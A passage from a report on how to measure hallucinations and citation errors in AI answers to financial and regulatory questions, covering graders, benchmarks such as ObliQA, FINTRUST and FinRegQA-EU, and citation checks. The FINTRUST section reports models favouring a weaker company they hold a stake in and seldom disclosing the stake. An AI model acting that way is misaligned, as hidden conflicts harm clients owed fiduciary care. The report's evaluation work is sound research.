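Their other signals come from token probabilities, which indicate how strongly the model favoured each word or part of a word over the alternatives. These worked better for exact facts. On the finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4. TopK, a score based on token probabilities, reached 0.75 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.72 for GPT-5.4. A classifier combining both kinds of signal reached 0.76 and 0.71, respectively.

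Across seven datasets and four models, the combined classifiers led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 comparisons. No method was best in every comparison. On summaries of invented financial texts, the best score for GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.61.

These methods don't need activations, but the provider has to return token probabilities, and some return very few. GPT-5.4's interface gave only the chosen token and no alternatives. Generating ten answers per question costs roughly ten times as much as generating one. The combined classifier also needs labelled examples from the bank's own task. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels in this study, so the scores measure agreement with its judgments.

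### What each grader misses and costs

| Grader | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The documents and enough time | Slips in long answers, errors that need another specialist | Highest |
| Language model as judge | Evidence or a reference answer, and written criteria | Plausible wrong figures, errors it would make itself | Low per answer |
| Entailment model | The right passage | Ratios, margins and altered numbers | Very low |
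| Recalculation | The right inputs and formula | Anything that isn't a calculation | Low to run, costly to set up |
| Probe on activations | A model the bank runs itself, and labelled examples | Over half the errors at a 20% review budget | Almost nothing per answer |
| Uncertainty signals | Repeated answers, token probabilities | Errors the model repeats with confidence | Several times the cost of an answer |

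Human grading is the most trustworthy, but it doesn't scale. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which grades investment reports written by AI, each annotator needed tens of hours per report. By comparison, Guo and colleagues put the cost per query at $0.003 for their small detector and $0.047 for GPT-4o in the same role.

A judge needs clear criteria. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a written scoring guide raised the correlation between a judge's scores and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627. The correlation for human graders was 0.965.

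Entailment models take little compute, but they handle numbers badly. Guo and colleagues found that general-purpose ones fail on ratios and margins even when they have the right passage. *NumPert* (2025) also found that leading models made many mistakes when checking claims with altered numbers, especially when a number was hidden or made negative.

Recalculating a calculated figure can be much safer than having a judge grade it. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) compared the two methods on the same answers. Its program uses XBRL, the machine-readable labels that companies attach to figures in their filings. The program determines the inputs and formula without relying on the model's answer, and abstains if it can't do so.

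On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, the judge accepted 87 of about 232 wrong answers and only 166 of about 368 correct ones. VeriFin accepted 304 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. These questions suit VeriFin because they were built from the same XBRL calculations it uses. On 403 questions from another set, answered by GPT-5.5, VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers, while the judge accepted 31. But VeriFin also rejected 28 correct answers and abstained on 80 questions. Some of its false rejections came from choosing the wrong period, such as checking a correct 2025 figure against 2026 data.

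A bank can combine these methods by recalculating figures wherever it has structured data and using a judge for the remaining claims.

### When a person has to settle the label

Some claims need interpretation before they can be labeled. Guo and colleagues examined 12 cases in which their experts disagreed with GPT-4o. Five involved hedged language about risks, four involved figures that the company had later restated, and three did not state the period. If Norhaven corrected its 2024 revenue from $320 million to $316 million, both numbers would appear in its filings, and a person would have to decide which one the question referred to. A person should also check "unverifiable" claims, since the search may have missed the right page.

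Disagreement between graders is another reason to involve an expert. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends expert review over averaging the scores, because an average hides the disagreement.

Responses on which the model judges agree also need review. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts. DeepSeek tended to grade more strictly than the researcher, and Claude more leniently.

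After weighting, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. These figures imply that both judges were wrong on about 6% of the responses they agreed on, or roughly 150 of 2,748. DeepSeek made only about 105 errors on the responses they disagreed on, so a review of disagreements would have missed more than half of its errors.

A bank that uses two judges should have experts label the disputed answers and a random sample of the agreed ones, without showing them the judges' verdicts. At least two experts should label some of the same answers, so the bank can see how often they disagree. The bank will also need the experts' labels to correct its measured hallucination rate for the judges' mistakes.

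## Questions about financial rules

The invented monthly audit requirement in the Norhaven answer takes longer to check than the wrong margin, because the grader has to confirm that none of the rules that apply to the firm include it.

### Why a rule is harder to score than a figure

The correct answer to a question about financial rules depends on the jurisdiction and the type of firm. A question about minimum capital can have one correct answer in London and another in Frankfurt, so it has no single reference answer unless it names the country.

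*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) points out that provisions in different chapters of a rulebook often have nearly identical wording but differ in scope or exemptions. A model can therefore quote a real provision accurately and still give a wrong answer, because the provision applies to another kind of firm.

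Many questions also can't be answered from a single provision. Ju and Lee (2026) built a set of 231 questions about South Korea's rules on research funding for *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*. A complete answer may have to combine a duty from a statute, conditions from a decree and a threshold from an official notice. An answer that gives only the duty contains no false statement but can still lead a firm to break the rules, so the scorer has to check for omissions as well as invented claims.

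Even experts sometimes label financial rules differently. For *ComplianceNLP* (2026), three compliance experts labelled sentences from American and European securities rules and the Basel III rules on bank capital. Their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It fell to 0.78 for references from one provision to another, mainly because some of these references are only implied. Experts would probably disagree more about how a rule applies to a particular firm.

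### A German liability cap before and after its amendment

Rules also change. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) describe an auditor who approves a company's accounts on March 10, 2020, after negligently overlooking serious irregularities in them. The company loses €1.2 million as a result and wants all of it back from the auditor. At the time, Section 323 of the German Commercial Code capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million for a company of this kind, so the correct answer is that the company can recover only €1 million.

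A later amendment raised the cap to €1.5 million for companies whose securities don't trade on a regulated market. If the auditor had made the same mistake after the change, the company could recover the full €1.2 million, so the old answer would be wrong. The old answer remains correct for the 2020 audit, no matter when someone asks. A reference answer therefore needs the date of the events as well as the date of the question.

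Prior and colleagues tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. For 115 of them, the answer depended on an amendment made after November 1, 2024, which the models had not seen in training. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these, but its reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. The share of right outcomes rose to 47% with ordinary web search, and to 83% when the system searched only the text in force on the relevant date.

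Models also make the opposite mistake and apply the current rule to an old case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that this happened often, although a simple hint about dates helped. In Prior and colleagues' tests, models did significantly better on recent cases than on older ones only when they used web search, so search engines may be part of the cause.

Few test suites check for such errors. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) audited 53 legal test suites and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it applies. This is slightly overstated, because the 53 include the German questions, whose judge scores whether the model applied the right version.

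### ObliQA and the RePASs score

Much current work on financial rules starts from ObliQA, a set of questions that Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RIRAG*. They used 40 documents, about 640,000 words, from the rulebook of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. GPT-4 Turbo received one passage, or several on a topic such as money laundering, and wrote questions that a compliance officer might ask. An entailment model then removed questions that didn't fit their passages. About three quarters of the remaining 27,869 questions have only one source passage.

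The regulator's experts reviewed 991 questions and found all of them realistic. They judged 87% of the accompanying passages relevant, and another 9% relevant but not a direct answer. The list of passages for a question may still be incomplete, since Deußer and colleagues found that a passage similar to the listed one is often also a valid answer.

In the RIRAG task (short for regulatory information retrieval and answer generation), a system has to find the relevant passages and then write one answer that covers every obligation in them. Gokhan and colleagues score the answer with RePASs, which needs no reference answer because it compares the answer with the passages:

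RePASs = (*E* − *C* + *O* + 1) / 3

*E* measures support. An entailment model estimates the probability that each sentence in the passages supports each sentence in the answer. The program keeps the highest probability for each answer sentence and averages these over the answer. *C* measures contradiction in the same way. *O* is the share of obligations in the passages that the answer covers. An obligation counts as covered if the estimated probability that some sentence in the answer states it is above 0.7. Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

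Suppose a passage of the capital rule requires Norhaven to hold a quarter of its fixed costs as capital and to report the amount every quarter. The system states the minimum correctly, leaves out the reporting duty and adds the invented monthly audit. If the two sentences get support values of 0.95 and 0.05 and contradiction values of 0.02 and 0.10, then *E* is 0.50, *C* is 0.06 and *O* is 0.50, which gives a score of 0.65. Without the invented duty, the score would be 0.81. But in an answer with nine well-supported sentences and one invented duty, the invention would lower the score by only about 0.03, so a serious hallucination in a long answer can have little effect on the score.

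An answer with no support, no contradictions and no coverage still scores 0.33, so the 0.47 that GPT-4 Turbo achieved with keyword search is only 0.14 above that baseline. Answers from the regulator's own experts scored 0.81. They covered every obligation, but their contradiction value was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for GPT-4 Turbo. The experts are unlikely to have contradicted their own rulebook so often, so the entailment model probably mislabels some consistent statements as contradictions.

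Developers can also exploit the score. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024) describes a system that copies the obligation sentences from the passages and joins them together. When a language model rewrote these sentences to make the answer more readable, the score dropped below the task's baseline.

### A model without the rulebook scores almost as well

In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues used ObliQA to test small models that a bank can run on its own hardware. They first divided the data again because the original training and test questions came from some of the same documents, so a search model could have been trained on the passages it would later have to find. They put 32 documents in the training set, six in a validation set and two in a final test set that they have not yet used. All their ObliQA results come from the validation set.

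One search system combines keyword search with a legal language model trained on the ObliQA questions. It placed the right passage among its top ten results 77% of the time, compared with 68% for keyword search alone and 26% for the legal model before this training.

Five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters then answered 150 questions from the retrieved passages. Fine-tuning three of them on fewer than 200 example answers from GPT-4o-mini raised their scores by 0.04 to 0.07. The gain was specific to this rulebook. On questions about Australian court cases, two of the three models did worse than before fine-tuning.

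As a control, two of the models answered without any passages.

| Model and setting | Support | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with passages, fine-tuned | 0.926 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.725 |
| Teuken-7B, no passages | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
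| Teuken-7B, with passages | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, with passages | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.735 |

Taking away the rulebook lowered each model's score by only 0.011, but when the researchers read the answers written without it, they found misstated obligations, missing conditions and no citations. Such answers score well because a vague statement contradicts little, and some sentence in the passages usually seems to support it. Of the score's three parts, only coverage clearly differed between answers written with the rulebook and those written without it.

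DeepSeek's answers were the least supported and the most contradicted in the table, but it still had the highest score because it listed nearly every obligation it was given.

Another weakness of RePASs in this setup is that it compares an answer with the passages the search returned. If the search returns the wrong provision, a model that repeats it faithfully can get a high score. The search missed the right passage 23% of the time, so this could affect many answers.

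Deußer and colleagues recommend that testers never rank systems by RePASs alone and always report the score of a model without documents for comparison. The same control would help with any automatic score. If removing the rulebook hardly lowers the score, the bank can't use that score to tell whether the answers are based on the rules.

### A checklist for each question

A tester can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what each answer must contain. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) did this in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* for a challenge run by the consultancy regenold. The challenge has 110 open questions about the EU's AI Act, each with up to five criteria written by an expert. One question is when a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk". The answer must mention high-impact capabilities, the computing threshold above which the law presumes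 them, and the European Commission's power to designate a model. It must also make clear that either the capabilities or a designation is enough.

GPT-5.4 graded each answer three times, marking each criterion as a pass or a fail. The researchers reported the share of criteria met and the share of questions with every criterion met. A program separately checked whether the system had cited the expected articles. The researchers tested five purpose-built assistants, along with three general systems for comparison.

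| System | Criteria met | Questions with all criteria met | Expected references found | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 89.1% | 93.9% | 83.1% |
| Ansvar AI | 95.1% | 90.3% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with RAG | 95.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 94.4% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 67.9% |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7% | 81.2% | 70.8% | 51.9% |
| Anonymous company | 88.7% | 80.6% | 67.7% | 39.6% |
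| General model with built-in search | 83.8% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| Anonymous university lab | 71.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% | 74.1% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems on the overall score, which also includes tone and speed. Their advantage came mostly from shorter answers and better references. On correctness, the top four systems were within about one question of one another, so a bank that mainly wants correct answers would have gained little from a specialist product.

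In a harder version, each system received a long scripted conversation before the question, and after it answered, the user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. This made little difference to the best systems. The general model with built-in search improved from 71% of questions fully correct to 77%, apparently because the objection gave it a second chance.

The judge's verdicts were stable, with scores varying very little between repeated runs. Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. To check for such errors, a person reviewed 50 verdicts and agreed with all of them. But the judge was instructed never to question the criteria, so the agreement shows only that it applied them as written.

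Some of the criteria are debatable. Systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system that only structures or deduplicates information counts as high-risk when it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act. The checklist requires a clear "no", and 45 of the judge's 48 verdicts were fails, typically because the system had answered "not necessarily". Yet the exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as noted in the harder version's scripted conversation, so "not necessarily" is a defensible answer. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

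The reference answers describe the law as of May 1, 2026, but an amendment with new deadlines and prohibitions took effect on July 27, and testing continued until about mid-August. A system that looked up the new law in August could have lost marks for answers that were correct under the amendment.

The challenge doesn't test financial law, so a bank can't use its scores to judge how a system would handle capital or conduct rules. The design would be easy to adapt, though. A checklist for the Norhaven question could require the correct minimum, the reporting duty and any exemption for small firms. But an answer that meets every criterion can also contain invented duties, which the judge may not notice, so a bank should also check each remaining claim in the answer.

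### Disclosure duties and Chinese rules

An adviser's system has to follow rules as well as describe them. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Of its 15,680 items, 2,560 concern disclosure and fiduciary duty, the duty to put the client's interests first. The researchers paired a company whose share price had risen with one whose price had fallen, and gave the model recent prices and social media posts about them. The instructions also gave the model an ownership interest in one of them.

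Most of the 11 models tended to favour the weaker company when they had a stake in it, whereas a model that ignored its stake would make the same choice whichever company it owned. The models mentioned the stake in 0.46% to 14.1% of cases, and explicit instructions to be transparent made their choices worse.

The disclosure rates are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues counted mentions in the reasoning for models that reason at length before answering, and a client might never see that reasoning. The 14.1% comes from one of these models, DianJin-R1. The task also asked for a simple prediction, which left little room for a disclosure, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Failures to disclose are omissions rather than hallucinations, so a bank should report them separately.

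*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CNFinBench, a Chinese suite with 29 tasks and 11,947 single questions, plus 321 longer dialogues. One task has 675 questions about practical cases, based on Chinese financial laws such as the Commercial Bank Law. The researchers tested 22 models on a selection of these.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best compliance score, 59.3 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 41.2. Models trained for finance scored between 6.2 and 54.4. On average, the models scored 3.24 for correct terminology but 2.86 for agreement with the rules. They could use a term such as "know your customer" correctly but describe a binding legal duty as a vague goal. A compliance officer who judges an answer by its vocabulary could therefore trust it too much.

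The scores probably understate the models' knowledge. Ding and colleagues dropped questions that three of the models all answered correctly, which made the test harder than ordinary work. They also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. GLM-4.5 scored 1.7% on a yes-or-no fraud task, where guessing should give about 50%, so at least some of its failures must have come from the format of its answers.

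### Where reference answers come from and how they expire

Experts can write questions about the situations that matter most to a firm, but their work is slow and reflects their own preferences. One person wrote all the criteria for the regenold challenge, and a second reviewed them. When the law changes, someone has to reread the answers. The regenold data lists the articles that support most answers, so a reviewer can start with the answers that rely on the amended articles.

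A program can generate thousands of questions from a rulebook and generate new ones when the rulebook changes, but the results need checking. The legal experts who reviewed Prior and colleagues' generated questions rejected 385 of 697, some because the answer contained legal errors and others because the amendment didn't affect the outcome. Ju and Lee had to correct the lists of provisions for 38% of their items. A generated set also keeps its old passages until someone runs the program again, so a system that reads the current rulebook could lose marks for a correct answer.

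Regulators' own replies to firms, which *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) uses for EU rules, carry the most authority on points that experts dispute. But they cover only what firms have asked, and models may have seen the published replies in training. The replies can also become outdated if a regulator changes its interpretation of a rule without changing the text.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how quickly a test suite goes out of date. They had based an earlier set of Thai legal questions on the law as it stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text. When they gave models the current text instead of the text in force at the time of the case, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 if the rule itself had changed, but did not fall if only the wording had changed.

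Test designers can limit the problem by storing the jurisdiction, the type of firm, the date of the events and the text of the provision with each reference answer in the question bank. When a rule changes, they can keep the old question with its original date and add a copy dated after the change. For the German audit question, the correct answers would be €1 million for March 2020 and €1.2 million for the later date. The pair would also test whether the system can choose the right version of the rule.

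## Checking citations to laws and rules

A citation lets a compliance officer check one provision instead of searching a whole rulebook. It helps only if the provision exists, was in force on the relevant date, and supports the claim, and if the answer doesn't leave out other provisions it needs.

Suppose the bank's system answers the question about Norhaven's capital again, this time with five citations. In this invented rulebook, the current capital rule replaced an older one in 2024, and the question is about 2025.

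| Citation | What the answer cites it for | What a lawyer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The minimum is a quarter of fixed costs | Correct |
| Article 14 | The definition of fixed costs | Correct |
| Article 112 | An auditor must confirm the amount monthly | The provision doesn't exist |
| Article 7 of the old rule | Small firms may hold less | The provision was no longer in force |
| Article 30 | Firms must hold the capital in cash | The article is about staff pay, so it doesn't support the claim |
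| None | Nothing | Article 54, which requires a quarterly report, is missing |

### Does the provision exist?

A program can look up each citation in a database, but the result depends on how complete the database is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, showed this using 400 answers from four commercial models to questions about Ukrainian law. The database listed every statute article that a program had found in court decisions. When it covered about 33,000 decisions, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later it covered 58 million decisions, and the rate for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%.

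All 54 citations that the early version flagged were real. The later version flagged four. Two of these had article numbers higher than the last one in the code, and one was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed provision. A bank should therefore look up citations in the official text of the law, including repealed versions.

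Checking only whether a cited provision exists can miss most faulty citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions without giving them documents, and a judge classified 5,140 of their citations. The judge rated 53.2% correct. Another 45.2% named a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% named one that didn't exist. Even a perfect existence check would have caught only about one in 30 of the faulty citations.

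The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but a legal team verified the citations in a sample of answers and agreed with 91% of its judgments on whether an answer contained a faulty citation. The team found no answers that GPT-5.4 had wrongly flagged as containing one.

Newer models don't always invent fewer sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft American legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations to court cases. The share that didn't exist or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, so a reviewer had more to check.

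### Was it in force?

Some test suites include direct questions about changes in the law. *LexKairos* (2026), for example, tests whether models can tell if a given version of a statute was in force on a given date. A bank could also have a judge check the citations in its system's answers, perhaps using a list of replaced documents and their replacements.

An incomplete list can do more harm than good. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced, chosen because the publisher records every replacement. Each judge saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. The researchers removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement. They then added a list with half of the replacements deleted, so it wrongly described 24 of the old standards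 as in force.

| Judge | Caught without the list | Caught with the incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

With a complete list, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same. They caught fewer when the list was incomplete. Warning them that it was incomplete reversed most of that drop for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

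The researchers also asked each question with a date before the replacement, when the old standard was the right one to cite. A test suite for financial rules needs such controls because a judge that objects to every old citation would otherwise score well. It also needs cases that Shah and colleagues left out, in which an amendment changes one article but the rest of the document stays in force. Akarajaradwong and colleagues handle these in their Thai test suite by storing every dated version of every section, so a program can look up the text in force on the date of each case without a judge.

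### Does it support the claim?

Someone has to read the provision to answer this question. Language models can do some of this work, but they often accept a passage that is merely on the right topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in American court opinions and legal briefs and gave 14 model configurations the text at the new location. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in the opinions and 52% to 83% in the briefs.

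The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In the court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but also flagged 35% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4% of the sound citations but caught only 37% of the wrong pages. Explicitly telling the models to check the cited page raised the catch rate in the opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also led to more false alarms.

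Some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. The test also left out statutes and regulations, but models would probably have similar trouble with the near-identical provisions of a financial rulebook.

Citations to web pages have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with links to their sources. The test used 130 general research questions. For each cited claim, the researchers checked whether the link worked, and a judge checked whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

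| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the judge verified between 39% and 77% of the cited claims. More searching lowered the verified share. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the problem.

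A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so the failed claims weren't necessarily false. The program also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. These rules probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, but they apply equally to every model and can't easily explain the gap between 77% and 39%.

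### Citation precision, recall and F1

The checks so far look at the citations an answer contains. To find missing ones, the tester needs a list of the provisions that a good answer would cite. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that are on the list, and citation recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. Citation F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

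This equals twice the number of matches divided by the number of citations in the answer plus the number on the list.

Suppose the regulator's own answer to the Norhaven question cites Articles 13 and 54. The system cited five provisions, and only Article 13 matches. The system's precision is 1/5, or 0.20, its recall is 1/2, or 0.50, and its F1 is 2 × 1 / (5 + 2), or 0.29. Article 14 is real, in force and relevant, but it counts as wrong and lowers the score as much as Article 112, which doesn't exist.

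### FinRegQA-EU

In September 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich used citation F1 in *FinRegQA-EU*, a test suite of 2,138 questions that firms and others had sent to EU regulators. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which covers banks and payment services, had answered 1,868 of them, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the other 270.

Two open models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Apertus, answered the questions. The prompt named the relevant law and gave some background, but it didn't include the text of the law, so the models had to cite from memory. Three judges, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

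- accuracy, or agreement with the regulator's answer
- completeness, or coverage of its key points
- topic coherence, or whether the answer stays on the subject
- citation quality, or how specific and correct the references are

Both models stayed on topic, with average coherence scores between 4.1 and 4.6, but their accuracy averaged only 1.9 to 2.4.

The researchers measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

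α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how much the judges' scores differ on the same answers, and *D*ₑ is how much they would differ if the scores were assigned to answers at random. If *D*ₒ is 0.5 and *D*ₑ is 2.0, alpha is 0.75. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

Agreement between each pair of judges, measured by alpha, was between 0.68 and 0.78 for accuracy. For citation quality it was 0.41 for Gemma and GLM, 0.35 for Qwen and Gemma, and only 0.014 for Qwen and GLM. Weighted kappa, a related measure, was 0.24 for Qwen and GLM. A gap like this between the two measures usually appears when one judge scores consistently higher than the other, so Qwen and GLM probably disagreed partly about how strict to be. The judges saw the regulator's answer but not the law, so they couldn't look up a citation that the regulator hadn't used.

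### Planted faults as training material

The ETH researchers planted four main kinds of error and used them to train a model, whereas other test suites use planted errors to test detectors.

| Fault | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law swap | The law, but not the article number | Article 28(3) of a directive on investment funds instead of Article 28(3) of Regulation 2022/2554 |
| Article swap | The article, but not the law | Article 126(3) of Regulation 2022/2554 |
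| Hallucinated citation | The answer gains an invented source | Article 731 of "Regulation (EU) No 9138/2039" |
| Hallucinated text | The answer gains an invented rule without a citation | Regulators may exempt branches with fewer than 50 employees |

Some of the faults don't fit their categories. The paper's main text defines a hallucinated citation as one to a provision that is outdated or not yet in force, but its worked example is a law that doesn't exist. The article swap is meant to produce a real but wrong provision, but Regulation 2022/2554 has only 64 articles, so any higher number cites an article that doesn't exist. A bank that reuses these faults should sort them by which of the four questions they fail. It also needs a separate check for hallucinated text, because a citation checker can't check a claim that has no citation.

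For training, the researchers kept 359 questions on which all three judges preferred the same model's answer and at least one preferred it by 1.5 points or more. They planted faults in the weaker answers and used the pairs to train Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour the better answer in each pair. The other two methods, Dr. DPO and GRPO, are variants of DPO designed to cope better with noisy labels and uneven groups of examples.

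The table shows the results on 100 held-out questions. The untuned model's citation-quality score follows from the published gains.

| Model | Overall judge score | Judges' citation quality | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.959 | about 1.76 | 0.245 | – | – |
| SFT | 2.281 | 2.173 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 1.832 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
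| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 1.796 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 1.767 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had the highest judge score but the lowest citation F1, so a bank that relied on the judges would have picked the model whose citations matched the regulator's least. None of the models was fit for use, since average accuracy was about 1.6 out of 5 for all four trained models, and SFT raised it by only 0.02.

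### Do judges reward answers for having more citations?

The researchers conclude that the judges took a dense list of references as a sign of a well-supported answer. The scores fit that explanation, since the SFT model gained 0.42 points for citation quality while its citation F1 fell. But its answers were also longer, and its score for topic coherence rose more, by 0.53 points, so the judges may partly have rewarded length or a more professional style.

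Evidence from another field also suggests that the number of citations isn't the whole explanation. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how four other judges, also unable to open the sources, chose between answers to scientific questions in 12,249 pairs. After allowing for length and content, they found that all four judges favoured answers that drew on a wider variety of sources. None significantly favoured answers with more citations, and one clearly preferred fewer.

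The two results are compatible because judges in *FinRegQA-EU* scored answers one at a time against criteria that reward specific article numbers, whereas Hou and colleagues had their judges choose the better of two answers. To test its own judge, a bank could add a few irrelevant but precise citations to some answers and score them again. If the scores rise, the judge is rewarding citations that don't support the answers.

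### What a low citation F1 can't prove

The ETH researchers also describe most of the SFT model's extra citations as hallucinated. Citation F1 can't show that, because it counts a citation as wrong whenever the regulator didn't use it. If the regulator cites two provisions, an answer that cites those two plus three other relevant ones scores 0.57.

If a typical official answer cites two provisions, the average scores imply roughly 0.6 matching citations per answer for the SFT model and 0.4 for the DPO model. The SFT model would also have added about 4.5 unmatched citations per answer, compared with the DPO model's 1.2. Many of those 4.5 may well be invented, since a small model was citing from memory, but some could be real and relevant.

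Another weakness is that the judges can give a higher mark for citation quality to an answer that misstates the rule than to a correct one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Article 97(1)(b) of PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, applies when someone pays an invoice with a credit line. The regulator says it does and cites four provisions of the directive. The SFT model, which got the higher mark, wrote 415 words with seven citations, misstated the rule and concluded only tentatively that the article should apply. The GRPO model answered correctly in 24 words and cited only Article 97(1)(b).

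By a simple count, citation F1 is about 0.2 for the long answer and 0.4 for the short one, so it ranks them correctly in this case. But the short answer's only citation was already in the question, so a program that just copied the question's citations would also score 0.4. Testers should report such a program's score as a baseline, because much of the untuned model's 0.245 may come from repeating citations in the question.

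The matching also needs testing, because the program extracts citations by their wording and has to treat "CRR, Article 92" and "Regulation (EU) No 575/2013, Article 92" as the same provision. With only 100 questions, the differences between 0.223, 0.229 and 0.245 are too small to rank the models reliably.

To count fabricated citations, the tester has to examine the ones that don't appear in the regulator's answer. A program can look each one up in the official text and check which version was in force on the date of the question. A lawyer, or a model judge given the text of the provision, can then decide whether it supports the claim. The report should give separate counts for citations that are fabricated (the provision doesn't exist), are out of date, don't support the claim, or are sound.

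### Following references from one rule to another

Missing provisions are hardest to find when one rule depends on another. In May 2026, Ju and Lee released RegOps-Bench, a set of questions about Korean research funding, and RefWalk, a system for answering them. Scores on RegOps-Bench don't measure performance on financial rules, but financial rules depend on one another in a similar way.

One test question is whether an institution needs approval to change the budget of a project with a foreign partner, and whether it still needs approval if the exchange rate moves. Article 28 of the spending standards requires approval and refers to Article 73, which lists the changes that need it. Both articles exempt changes caused only by exchange rates. A complete answer has to cite both.

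RefWalk works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the topic of the question and its conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved.
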